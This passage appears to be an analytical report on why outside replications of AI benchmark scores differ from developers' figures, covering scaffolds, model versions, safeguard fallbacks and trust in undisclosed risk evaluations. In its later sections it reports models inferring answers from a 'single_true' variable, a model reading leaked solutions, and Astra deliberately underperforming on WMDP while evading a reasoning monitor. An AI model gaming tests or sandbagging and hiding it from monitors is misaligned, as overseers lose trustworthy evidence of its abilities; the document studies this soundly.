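Stored records of each run can show where a gap comes from. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) tried this in May with two public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Both used the same version of GPT-4o, but the one with the Agentless scaffold scored 15.6 points higher than the one with the SWE-agent scaffold.

The records showed that SWE-agent had submitted no fix at all for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless for only 4. A tester can count a missing fix as a failure or leave the task out of the calculation. Leaving the tasks out reduces the gap to 13.3 points. The two gaps imply that SWE-agent solved about 116 tasks and Agentless about 194:

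| Treatment of missing fixes | SWE-agent | Agentless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 116/500 = 23.2% | 194/500 = 38.8% | 15.6 |
| Leave out | 116/450 = 25.8% | 194/496 = 39.1% | 13.3 |

The counting rule therefore explains 2.3 of the 15.6 points. Even if SWE-agent had solved all 50 tasks for which it submitted nothing, it would have reached 33.2%, more than 5 points behind. Differences between the scaffolds presumably explain most of the other 13.3 points, since the model was the same and chance would rarely produce so large a difference. Masters and colleagues did not break those 13.3 points down. The comparison doesn't use OpenAI's own score for GPT-4o, so the gap can't come from the developer inflating its score.

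Counting and grading rules can matter much more on other benchmarks. Masters and colleagues rescored stored results under different rules. On GPQA, the score changed by only 1.0 point. On tau-bench, it changed by up to 16.9 points depending on whether the grader checked the final state of the database or the sequence of the agent's actions, and this choice reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The largest change, 20.9 points, was on MLE-Bench, which uses data-science competitions. That figure somewhat overstates the effect of hidden choices, because it compares beating the median competitor with winning a gold medal, which few readers would confuse.

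Testers also rarely publish the information needed to notice such effects. Masters and colleagues examined the code of 50 popular projects for testing or training models. None reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score, and most dropped at least some failures without showing how many. They propose a "rollout card" containing the full record of each run, the rule that produced the score and a list of whatever the score leaves out.

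### How testers closed a 36-point gap

OpenAI's gpt-oss models provide the clearest example of a setup problem that looked like score inflation. OpenAI released the two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. It reported a score of 62.4% for the larger model on SWE-bench Verified, but the model scored 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The 36-point gap is about 180 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, far too many to be due to chance. OpenAI had not disclosed its scaffold or most of its tools, so outsiders could not rerun its test exactly.

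*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) starts from the leaderboard's logs, in which the model called a tool named apply_patch 860 times, although the scaffold had no such tool. OpenAI had trained the model to edit files with apply_patch, which explains these apparent hallucinations. Once Mavrin added the tool, this kind of failure disappeared.

To find out which other tools the model would try to use, Mavrin gave it 651 pieces of its own reasoning from the logs, without defining any tools, and recorded which tools it called. When asked directly, the model named more than 170 tools, most of them invented. Mavrin kept the ones that the model also called in practice, mainly tools for listing folders, searching, and opening and editing files. The model didn't reliably use these tools when he defined them in the part of the prompt that OpenAI's documentation recommends, but it did when he moved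 the definitions to the system message at the start.

The other problem was the message format. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a format of its own called Harmony, while most testing software uses Chat Completions and converts between the two, with some loss. *ReCUBE* (2026), a different coding benchmark, gives an idea of the damage. Its testers ran gpt-oss-20b in mini-SWE-agent and counted about 25 format errors per task. Mavrin wrote a scaffold that uses Harmony directly and ran gpt-oss-20b in it:

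| Benchmark and reasoning effort | OpenAI (%) | Mavrin (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high | 60.7 | 60.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium | 53.2 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025 with tools, medium | 90.4 | 91.7 |

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, in the high-effort runs, Mavrin restarted any attempt that ran out of room for text until the model finished, which could have raised the score. The medium-effort runs didn't use this rule and matched OpenAI's figure just as well. Second, Mavrin tested the smaller model, but the 36-point gap was for the larger one. Gupta and colleagues have since tested the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, in their own scaffold, where it scored 64.6%, slightly above OpenAI's figure.

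Almost all of the 36 points therefore came from the setup. Mavrin made both changes before running the benchmarks, so it isn't clear how much the tools and the format each contributed. OpenAI is still partly responsible for the confusion, because disclosing the tools would have spared outsiders months of uncertainty about its score.

### How to tell setup from inflation

The direction of the gaps is weak evidence of whether developers reported their scores honestly. Unsuitable tools, faulty hosts and tight limits mostly lower scores, so an outsider with a generic setup will usually score lower than even an honest developer. Either a generic setup or a dishonest developer would produce a positive average like Donahue's. The concentration of gaps in coding tests doesn't help much to separate the two explanations, because a dishonest developer would also have the most opportunity to inflate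 scores there.

A better test is whether the gaps remain when outsiders improve their setup. Gupta and colleagues come closest to running this test. They used one scaffold for all models, with small adjustments for each family, on four coding and command-line benchmarks. Of 66 published scores, 44 fell within the margin of error of their own results, 17 were below it and 5 were above it. If developers commonly inflated their scores, far more than 5 should have been above it.

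On SWE-bench Verified, Amazon's study gives both the published score and its own for 14 Claude, Gemini and GPT models, including gpt-oss. The published scores are higher by 0.1 points on average and by 1.0 at most. The gaps CAISI found for two Chinese models on this benchmark averaged 11 points. On Terminal-Bench 2 with limits, the published scores for 11 models from the same three families are 3.4 points lower on average than Amazon's. For example, Google reported 47.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, and Amazon measured 63.6%. Amazon's scores are also higher for newer models. GPT-6 Astra scored 77.7% on DeepSWE in Amazon's scaffold, compared with the 74.1% OpenAI reported.

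This is good evidence against widespread inflation on these benchmarks, with some qualifications. Amazon's team set out to reach the published scores, and adjusting a scaffold until it reaches a score shows that the score is achievable, but not that it is typical. However, the team also reproduced all six published scores for models it added to the older benchmarks after the main tests, when the scaffold already existed. SWE-bench Pro is less reliable than the other three benchmarks because its public version lets models find the real fix in the project's history. Gupta and colleagues estimate that this raises some scores by up to 6.9%, and it could have affected either Amazon's scores or the developers'. The results also don't rule out contamination, which would raise both sets of scores.

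An exact rerun would be more decisive for a single disputed score. If an outsider used the developer's scaffold, limits and settings and still scored 8 points lower, the developer would have to explain the gap. Such reruns are becoming easier where the developer's scaffold is a public product, such as Claude Code or Codex. But the outsider would also need to know how much memory and time the developer allowed, and some conditions are hard to copy. Anthropic has noticed, though not formally measured, that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly. A developer can reserve machines for its tests, while outsiders usually share them with paying customers.

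Transcripts can reveal the cause of a gap without a rerun. Mavrin identified the missing tool from the leaderboard's logs, and transcripts would also show truncated answers, timeouts and tasks that the tester dropped. They can also expose inflated scores. IQuest-Coder, a model with 40 billion parameters, scored higher than much larger models on SWE-bench, but a developer known as Xeophon found that the test environment contained later versions of the code and the model had read the answers there, The Decoder reports. Because the faulty setup inflated the published score, the inflation is not evidence that anyone lied.

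Even with complete information, people can disagree about which setups are fair. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* finds that developers' scores exceed the best results from open scaffolds by 2% to 4%, and attributes this to prompts, extra computing power and "candidate selection," in which the software generates several solutions and submits the most promising one. The score describes the product fairly if customers get the same software, but if the developer built it only for the benchmark, customers will get worse results than the system card suggests, even though an exact rerun would confirm the score.

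### One scaffold for every model, or the best for each?

Outside testers disagree about how much to adapt their setup to each model. Many use the same simple scaffold for all of them. Vals AI gives models only a command line on SWE-bench Verified, so that the result depends more on the model than on the software around it. The Center for AI Safety uses a similarly bare scaffold, Terminus-2, for SWE-bench Pro. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that this is meant to make comparisons fair. The SWE-bench maintainers also run a command-line leaderboard. They make general fixes to its setup but don't tune it to raise scores.

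The main argument for a standard scaffold is that there is no clear point at which to stop tuning. A tester who spends a month tuning for one model and a day for another is partly measuring their own effort. Tuning on the benchmark can also raise the score without making the model more useful. A standard scaffold is also cheap to run and easy for others to copy, whereas commercial agents change often.

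Critics reply that a shared scaffold, even one meant to be neutral, suits some models better than others. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude models did better when the prompt set a target such as 50 or more tool calls, but the same prompt made Gemini and Grok models issue empty calls until they reached the target. GPT models tend to edit files with apply_patch, while Grok 4.20 did better with separate tools for viewing and editing and with line numbers turned off. The 26% score for gpt-oss-120b, which badly misrepresented the model's coding ability, came from a standard scaffold that its maintainers had deliberately not adapted to any model.

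Epoch AI thinks a standard scaffold is usually good enough for comparing models, but that measuring the frontier of what AI can do requires leading products such as Claude Code. A standard scaffold doesn't seem good enough for comparisons, though, when a model has unusual requirements, as gpt-oss does. It is most trustworthy for models trained to work with many different tools. Testers can check the logs for signs of trouble, such as repeated calls to tools that don't exist.

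There is a stronger case for using the best scaffold when checking a system card. The developer's score normally describes what the model can do with good software, so a lower score in a bare scaffold doesn't contradict it. A standard scaffold measures how well the model works with tools its developer didn't choose, which can matter more to a customer who plans to use the model in their own software.

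*Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends that testers who want to measure the model itself run it in several scaffolds and report how much the conclusions change. Epoch AI now does some of this by showing results from Claude Code and Codex alongside its own scaffold. This raises the cost, since three scaffolds need about three times as many runs. Testers could save money by using the extra scaffolds only when their score disagrees with the developer's, but they would then examine disagreements more closely than matches, as they already do when they look for a reliable host.

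## Whether outsiders tested the same model

Even with a good scaffold, a replication can fail because the outsider tested a different model. Developers have published scores for versions they never released, or for settings that use more computing power than customers can buy. The public version of a frontier model may also refuse questions about biology or hacking, or pass them to a weaker model. A low independent score then partly reflects these safeguards.

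### o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known case involves OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In December 2024, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced that o3 had solved over 25% of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. No other model had solved more than about 2%. Chen said the result used "aggressive" test-time compute, meaning the computing power a model uses while answering. OpenAI released o3 the following April. Within days, Epoch AI tested the released model and found that it solved about 10%, according to a BusinessGhana news report.

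Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page gives three possible reasons for the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold or more compute, and it tested o3 on an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a newer set of 290. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's runs, so it couldn't tell which of these mattered.

The change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means o3 solved about 29. If every problem in the older set of 180 is also in the newer set or among the ten that Epoch AI has made public, o3 could have solved at most about 39 of the older problems, counting all 29 successes and all ten public problems. That would be a score of 22%.

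Compute could explain much more of the difference in scores. OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score, which matched what Epoch AI later measured. Epoch AI's token limit was also fairly tight by later standards. In November 2025 it raised the limit tenfold, to one million tokens per problem, because models increasingly exceeded the old one. It isn't clear how often o3 did.

None of this requires OpenAI to have tested a different model, and the results for the smaller o3-mini suggest that the setup alone could have produced the gap. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's score of over 32% for o3-mini at high effort with Epoch AI's 11%. OpenAI's score was about three times Epoch AI's, compared with two and a half times for o3, and Epoch AI suggested the same three causes.

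### Two versions of o3 on ARC-AGI

The o3 that customers got was a different model from the one tested in December. The clearest evidence is from the ARC Prize Foundation, which tested both versions on its ARC-AGI puzzles. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports the December scores, and *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports the April scores.

| Version of o3 | Setting | ARC-AGI-1 score (%) |
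|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Within ARC Prize's $10,000 compute limit | 75.7 |
| December 2024 | 172 times as much compute | 87.5 |
| April 2025 | Low effort | 41 |
| April 2025 | Medium effort | 53 |

At medium effort, the released model returned no answer on 7 of the 100 tasks. Getting all seven right would have raised its score to only 60%. At high effort it answered just 37 tasks, and these tended to be the easier ones, so ARC Prize left that setting off its leaderboard.

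OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that customers could not get the compute available to the December version. The December version had trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while the released one was not trained directly on it. ARC Prize added a notice to its December post and now calls that version "o3-preview."

OpenAI had given some warning at the April launch, when Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said that the company had optimized the released model for cost, speed and real-world use, and that its benchmark scores might differ as a result. Those changes may well have made it a better product, but for almost four months the best-known o3 scores came from a model that customers never received.

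### OpenAI's access to the problems

The public learned of OpenAI's funding for FrontierMath only on December 20, 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later stated that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had both the problems and the solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalizing. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding publicly, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about it.

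In reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI staff denied training on them. Epoch AI's lead mathematician still would not vouch for the o3 score until Epoch AI had run its own test of the model.

The 10% score is some evidence that the released model had not memorized the solutions, since a model that had should have done much better. It is little evidence about the December version, which Epoch AI never got to test.

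Later results show no sign that access helped. Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level problems that OpenAI also funded, and two of them are public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the other 48 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld 20. Across two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%). A model trained on those 28 should have done better on them than on the withheld problems, although eight successes are too few to rule out a small advantage from access.

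### How testers now produce and compare these scores

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model can reason at length and run Python code, and it submits its answer as a short program. Once it has used 660,000 tokens, it must answer in its next message, and the run stops at one million tokens. Scores normally cover only the private problems, now 285 in Tiers 1–3 and 41 in Tier 4. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the benchmark.

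Epoch AI keeps the results for the two versions on separate pages, and a matched pair is usable only within one version and tier.

Tier 4 has only 41 problems, so each is worth 2.4 points. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra 97.6%, or 40 of the 41. Scores for other models on that page changed several times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found that Claude Fable 5.1's Tier 4 score fell from 87.8% (36 problems) to 78% (32) and then rose to 83% (34) within about a day. The score on the page has since returned to 87.8%. OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect the performance of the available models, and that most scores vary by a few points with the scaffold, the run and the exact checkpoint (a saved version of the model).

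One of Epoch AI's newer benchmarks avoids the problem of access to solutions. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham) describes 68 mathematical problems that were all open in August 2026, so no funder could have had the answers when Epoch AI chose the problems. AI systems have to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget.

ARC Prize now publishes scores from two harnesses. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reports that Astra scores 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. OpenAI's launch page gives only the 99.9% score, with a footnote about the harness. Someone who got 63% with the standard harness could see from ARC Prize's figures that the lower score was expected.

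### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's published score for Llama 4 Maverick came from a variant that it never released. In 2025 Meta entered this variant on LMArena, a site that shows visitors two anonymous models' answers to the same question and ranks the models by which answers people prefer. BusinessGhana reports that Meta admitted in April to publicizing scores for a version that differed from the one it gave developers. According to Forlini, Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. The two statements are compatible if Meta thought the variant was a legitimate entry. But Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the company had "fudged" the results.

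Outsiders could not have rerun this test, because the score depended on votes from visitors to LMArena. The practical check was to enter the released model on the site and see how it ranked.

Meta's GPQA Diamond score for Maverick matched Epoch AI's closely enough that chance could explain the difference, but the match didn't reveal that Meta had used a different version of the model on LMArena. A developer can use different versions of a model for different benchmarks, so replicating one score doesn't establish which version produced the others.

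### Scores that include another model's answers

Safeguards can also put a second model's answers into a score. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has the same weights as Mythos 5 but adds classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or frontier AI development, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic (2026) explains in the system card that when a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Users of the programming interface get a refusal unless they have opted in to the same fallback.

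Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Testers triggered them much more often, presumably because benchmarks contain a larger share of science and security questions than ordinary use does. Testers disagreed about how to score the results. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The figures for Fable 5 below come from *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, and those for its successor come from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

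| Model | Test | Fallback counted (%) | Refusals counted as failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Vals Index | 75.14 | 74.92 |
| Fable 5 | GPQA Diamond | 93.18 | 55.56 |
| Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02 | 79.03 |

Vals AI's 93.18% on GPQA Diamond is a joint score for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The 37.6-point difference is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers. The joint score is close to the 92.6% that OpenAI's launch table lists for Fable 5, but it does not replicate that result because it includes another model's answers.

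Outsiders can still put limits on what the model would score without its safeguards. If it completes a share a of the tasks correctly by itself, and the safeguards interrupt a further share r, then

a ≤ score without safeguards ≤ a + r

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the safeguards interrupted Fable 5.1 on 23 of 267 tasks, or 8.6%. Without the interruptions, it could have scored anywhere from 79.0%, if it had failed all of those tasks, to 87.6%, if it had passed them all. On GPQA Diamond, the safeguards blocked Fable 5 on at least 37.6% of the questions. The same assumptions give a range of 55.6% to at least 93.2%, which is too wide to be a useful check on a published score.

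The problem is worse on cybersecurity tests. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* gives ExploitBench scores of 78% for Mythos 5 and 40% for Opus 4.8, and puts Fable 5 close to Opus 4.8 because of the fallback. When Anthropic ran cyber tests with blocking instead of fallback, Fable 5 made no progress. The same weights could therefore score almost 80%, about 40% or close to zero on a test of this kind, depending on the tester's access and settings.

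Other testers handled the refusals in different ways. Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers toward the score. They were used on about 8% of the tasks in its index for Fable 5, and it labels the newer model's score "max with fallback". Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, also reports a separate pass rate for the tasks that Fable 5 completed without help, which was 22.8%, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. This keeps Opus 4.8's work out of Fable 5's score, but it leaves out the subjects on which the safeguards intervene most. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required all prompts to be retained for 30 days, and ARC Prize did not want to expose its private puzzles.

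Testers can't always remove the affected questions in advance. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* found that on most of its biology benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after the model had started work. Typically, the model had already written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. In 40% of these refusals, it had opened a file of biological data, so the data rather than the question may have triggered the safeguard.

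Anthropic's published scores for Fable can also combine results from more than one model. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. To replicate such a score, an outsider has to use the same fallback model as well as the same scaffold.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Government testers can sometimes run models with the safeguards turned off, which few outsiders can arrange. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI did this with leading US models to compare their cyber capabilities with those of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so the testers did not need to have them turned off.

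The US models were well ahead. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, and the most severe outcome in each is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The most capable models managed this on 20 tasks on average and Kimi K3 on none. The institutes also used a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models finished it in six and seven.

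The institutes also had some trouble accessing Kimi K3. They published their results before Moonshot was due to release the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is therefore based on ExploitBench alone and has a larger margin of error than the other models' ratings, which are based on more tasks.

Turning the safeguards off is the right way to compare what the models can do, but it shows much less about what the public can do with them. Kimi K3 is the weaker model, yet someone without special access might get further with it than with Fable 5, whose safeguards stopped all progress on Anthropic's cyber tests. An outsider who tested only the public versions could therefore rank the models in the opposite order from the institutes, even if neither made a mistake.

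### How developers test each other's models

Developers run into the same safeguards when they test their rivals. OpenAI's launch page for Astra explains in footnotes how it handled Fable:

- On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, Claude Opus 5 answered the questions that Fable 5.1 refused.
- OpenAI left Fable out of three science tests because it refused most of the questions.
- On ExploitGym, a test of writing exploits, the scores listed for Fable come from Mythos.

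The "Claude Fable 5.1" column therefore contains one score that Fable shares with Opus 5 and another that belongs to Mythos. Readers can work this out from the footnotes, but anyone who copied only the table into a database would attribute both scores to Fable.

Using Mythos for ExploitGym was fair to Anthropic, because OpenAI also tested Astra without its production safeguards. Astra scored 42.4% and Mythos 5.1 scored 30.4%. OpenAI removed the test's six-hour limit for its own models, but it says they work fast enough that this made little difference. An ordinary customer couldn't check either number. The launched version of Astra refuses even to write a proof-of-concept exploit, so it would presumably score far below 42.4%.

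### Products that change after the system card

A model's safeguards can also change after its system card comes out. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 soon after launch and later restored it with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the restored version scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, Mercor's software benchmark, about 10 points lower than in June. Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier, which sends more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, so Fable 5 lost about half its lead. Fable 5's results on professional-services tasks hardly changed. An outsider who compared the restored version's coding scores with those in the June card could easily have concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated.

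Two models sometimes share a name. In August 2026 OpenAI put a new GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the earlier one in its coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) card distinguishes them by month, so a tester who reports a score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" has to give the month too.

Even OpenAI has given conflicting accounts of which settings represent Sol. Its launch page for Astra first listed Sol's score on a new version of ExploitBench as 5.5%, then as 11.5%. OpenAI told Forlini that it might go back to 5.5%, because the higher score used a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. The page now shows 5.5%, but in a footnote OpenAI calls this figure an artifact of a 300-turn limit that customers wouldn't face, which implies that it understates what they get.

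Mowshowitz had complained about a similar mismatch in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, arguing that the card's data did not reflect the version of o1 that OpenAI released. OpenAI has also released models with no system card at all, including GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv describes accidentally spending $6,000 to run GPT-5.2 Pro, instead of the ordinary GPT-5.2 Thinking, on the biology benchmark LAB-Bench. Without tools, Pro scored 78.3% on questions about scientific figures, roughly what Claude Opus 4.6 later scored with tools. Parv could not corroborate the result because OpenAI had published no safety-relevant scores for Pro.

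## What public scores imply for undisclosed risk evaluations

Someone who finds that a developer's benchmark scores are mostly accurate might extend the same trust to the tests that nobody else can run. The argument has three steps:

1. Outsiders who rerun a developer's public benchmarks mostly get similar scores.
2. The same people, using the same methods, run the developer's undisclosed evaluations.
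3. The undisclosed evaluations therefore deserve similar trust, and so do the conclusions about capability thresholds that rest on them.

Successful replications of public scores give some reason to trust a company's undisclosed risk evaluations, but not much. They are good evidence that the company doesn't make up its results, but much weaker evidence that it tried hard to find out what its model could do on a test of dangerous capabilities. That effort matters most when the company concludes that the model falls short of a threshold.

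### The case for extending trust

Much of the work of testing a model is the same for any subject. The team has to choose the right version and settings, keep requests from failing and count the results correctly. A team that did this badly would produce inaccurate scores in both coding and biology, and outsiders would notice the errors in the coding scores. The gpt-oss models also showed that a developer can know how to get far more out of its model than outsiders do, and that skill should carry over to other tests.

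A company that reports its coding scores honestly is probably honest about its undisclosed risk evaluations too. High coding scores attract customers, so a company willing to invent results would be tempted to invent those. Amazon's researchers found little sign of invented results when they checked published coding scores.

There is also some direct evidence that OpenAI takes care with private tests. One of its biology tests gave the model five candidate proteins without revealing that exactly one would bind to a target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that some interim versions of its models worked out the number from a variable in the test environment whose name included "single_true." OpenAI found this by reading transcripts and retired the test partly because of it. It published the explanation, although it could have dropped the test without comment.

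### Mistakes that only the developer can find

When OpenAI released o3, Epoch AI could check its FrontierMath score within days. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the scores on the protein-binding test, which look oddly low. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% with four attempts at each task, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. OpenAI's threshold for concern was 30%. If solving a task meant naming the one true binder, a model that picked candidates at random would have a one-in-five chance on each attempt and would solve 59% of the tasks within four attempts (1 − 0.8⁴).

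Scores that far below chance suggest that the models often named several candidates or none, or that the scoring was stricter than this. Either way, the scores are weak evidence that the models lacked the relevant knowledge. Yet this was one of only three automated tests OpenAI cited in July when it concluded that GPT-5.6 was below its Critical level for biology. An outsider with the tasks and the scoring rule could have raised the problem before OpenAI did.

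The methods behind a threshold conclusion can also be nothing like a benchmark. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had outgrown most of Anthropic's automated tests of this ability, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, got to see the survey questions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several weaknesses:

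- The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer on offer was a chance of less than 50%, which could mean 1% or 49%.
- Five people first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them, and one never directly answered the question.
- The survey's heading asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this a minor problem and the coarse answers a significant one.

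METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests of the model rather than on the survey. It also relied on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of science. Even if Anthropic's coding scores for Opus 4.6 are exactly right, that does not make the survey more reliable.

### Opposite incentives

A developer wants a high score on SWE-bench Pro because it attracts customers, but a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities can spare it burdensome safeguards. Once OpenAI thought Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity, it encrypted the saved versions of the model, monitored all internal work in which the model used tools, and paused any work that did not yet comply. It now also monitors customers' tool use for misbehavior, at what it calls significant computing cost.

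The main worry with a danger test is that the score is too low, rather than too high as with a public score. This can easily happen without anyone lying, because a team that stops improving its prompts and scaffold early can accurately report a score that understates what the model can do. Replicating public scores shows that a developer knows how to elicit a model's abilities, but not that it made the same effort on a test where a high score would be unwelcome.

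Readers can sometimes use published settings to compare roughly how much effort went into different evaluations. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic allowed its 5.1 model one million tokens for each question. In the RNA design test that Anthropic ran with Dyno Therapeutics, Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use and one million tokens for the whole task. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* puts the price of those tokens at $50 and estimates that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the resources.

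Anthropic may have kept the budget low to make the comparison with human participants fairer, since it told them to spend no more than two to three hours. The low budget also matters less because Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's threshold for notable capability anyway. But a test of how dangerous a model could be should also measure how much better it does with a bigger budget.

A Dyno test that OpenAI uses is more worrying, because the models score not far below the mark of 0.600. The model studies 5,000 variants of the outer shell of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, and predicts how well other variants will assemble. GPT-5.5 scored 0.528, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529 and Astra 0.528 on a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering. These scores are almost identical, although the models improved a great deal elsewhere. Noise in the laboratory data may make higher scores very difficult, or all three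 models may have needed better tools. In July OpenAI described the test computer as having a graphics processor, the hardware normally used to train large models, but the September card describes one that runs on an ordinary processor. The difference may not matter with so little data, but only someone with the unpublished sequences could find out.

A model could also score low on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This shows that Astra can hide its abilities when instructed to, but not that it does so on its own. If a model did so on its own, an outsider who reran the test would probably get the same low score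 and take it as confirmation.

Developers do sometimes conclude that their models are dangerous, so incentives don't explain everything. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level. On its biology tests for the lower, High level, OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get an upper bound on the model's ability. For most of its Critical biology tests, it also tests a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse.

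The cybersecurity rating is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because companies will pay for a model that finds flaws in their software. A Critical rating for biological weapons has less commercial benefit, so the incentive to elicit weakly is probably strongest in biology, where Astra has stayed below Critical.

### A threshold conclusion is not a score

Even if every undisclosed score were right, someone would still have to judge what the scores imply about the model's risk. Anthropic based its conclusion about CB-2 more on experts' opinions of the model's ideas and judgment than on its test results. According to the review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, only three experts gave feedback for chemical weapons on how much the model helped and whether its plans were feasible. The review still agreed with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2, a judgment Anthropic holds "with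 some uncertainty."

Risk conclusions also depend on how the threshold is worded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has changed its threshold for novel weapons. A model used to reach it by significantly helping people who might build such weapons, but now it must be able to replace scarce experts. Anthropic placed the earlier Mythos 5 below CB-2 but thought that, without safeguards, it could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, which seems to meet the old threshold. There may be good reasons for the new wording, but the same evidence can lead to different conclusions under the two definitions, and replication could not show which definition is better.

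OpenAI's cutoffs for its biology tests are also judgments, which is why it calls them "indicative thresholds." It set the cutoffs for three of the four tests of Critical capability after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it warns that it expects to change them. An outsider could reproduce the model's score exactly and still disagree with the cutoff.

### How much a replication should change someone's mind

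A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose a reader is 70% confident that a developer's process for its undisclosed evaluations is sound, meaning it elicits the model's abilities well and reports the results faithfully. Suppose also that public scores replicate 95% of the time for a developer with a sound process and 85% of the time for one with an unsound process. The second figure is high because a developer can easily take care over its public scores but not its private tests.

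By Bayes' rule, the reader's confidence after a successful replication is

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.85) = 0.665 / 0.920 = 72%

After a failure it is

(0.70 × 0.05) / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.15) = 0.035 / 0.080 = 44%

A success adds only 2 points because it was likely either way. A failure takes away 26 points because, on these assumptions, it is three times as likely under an unsound process. The results depend heavily on the assumptions, which are invented in every row of this table:

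| Starting confidence | Scores replicate if sound | Scores replicate if unsound | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 85% | 72% | 44% |
| 50% | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| 70% | 95% | 50% | 82% | 19% |
| 70% | 95% | 95% | 70% | 70% |
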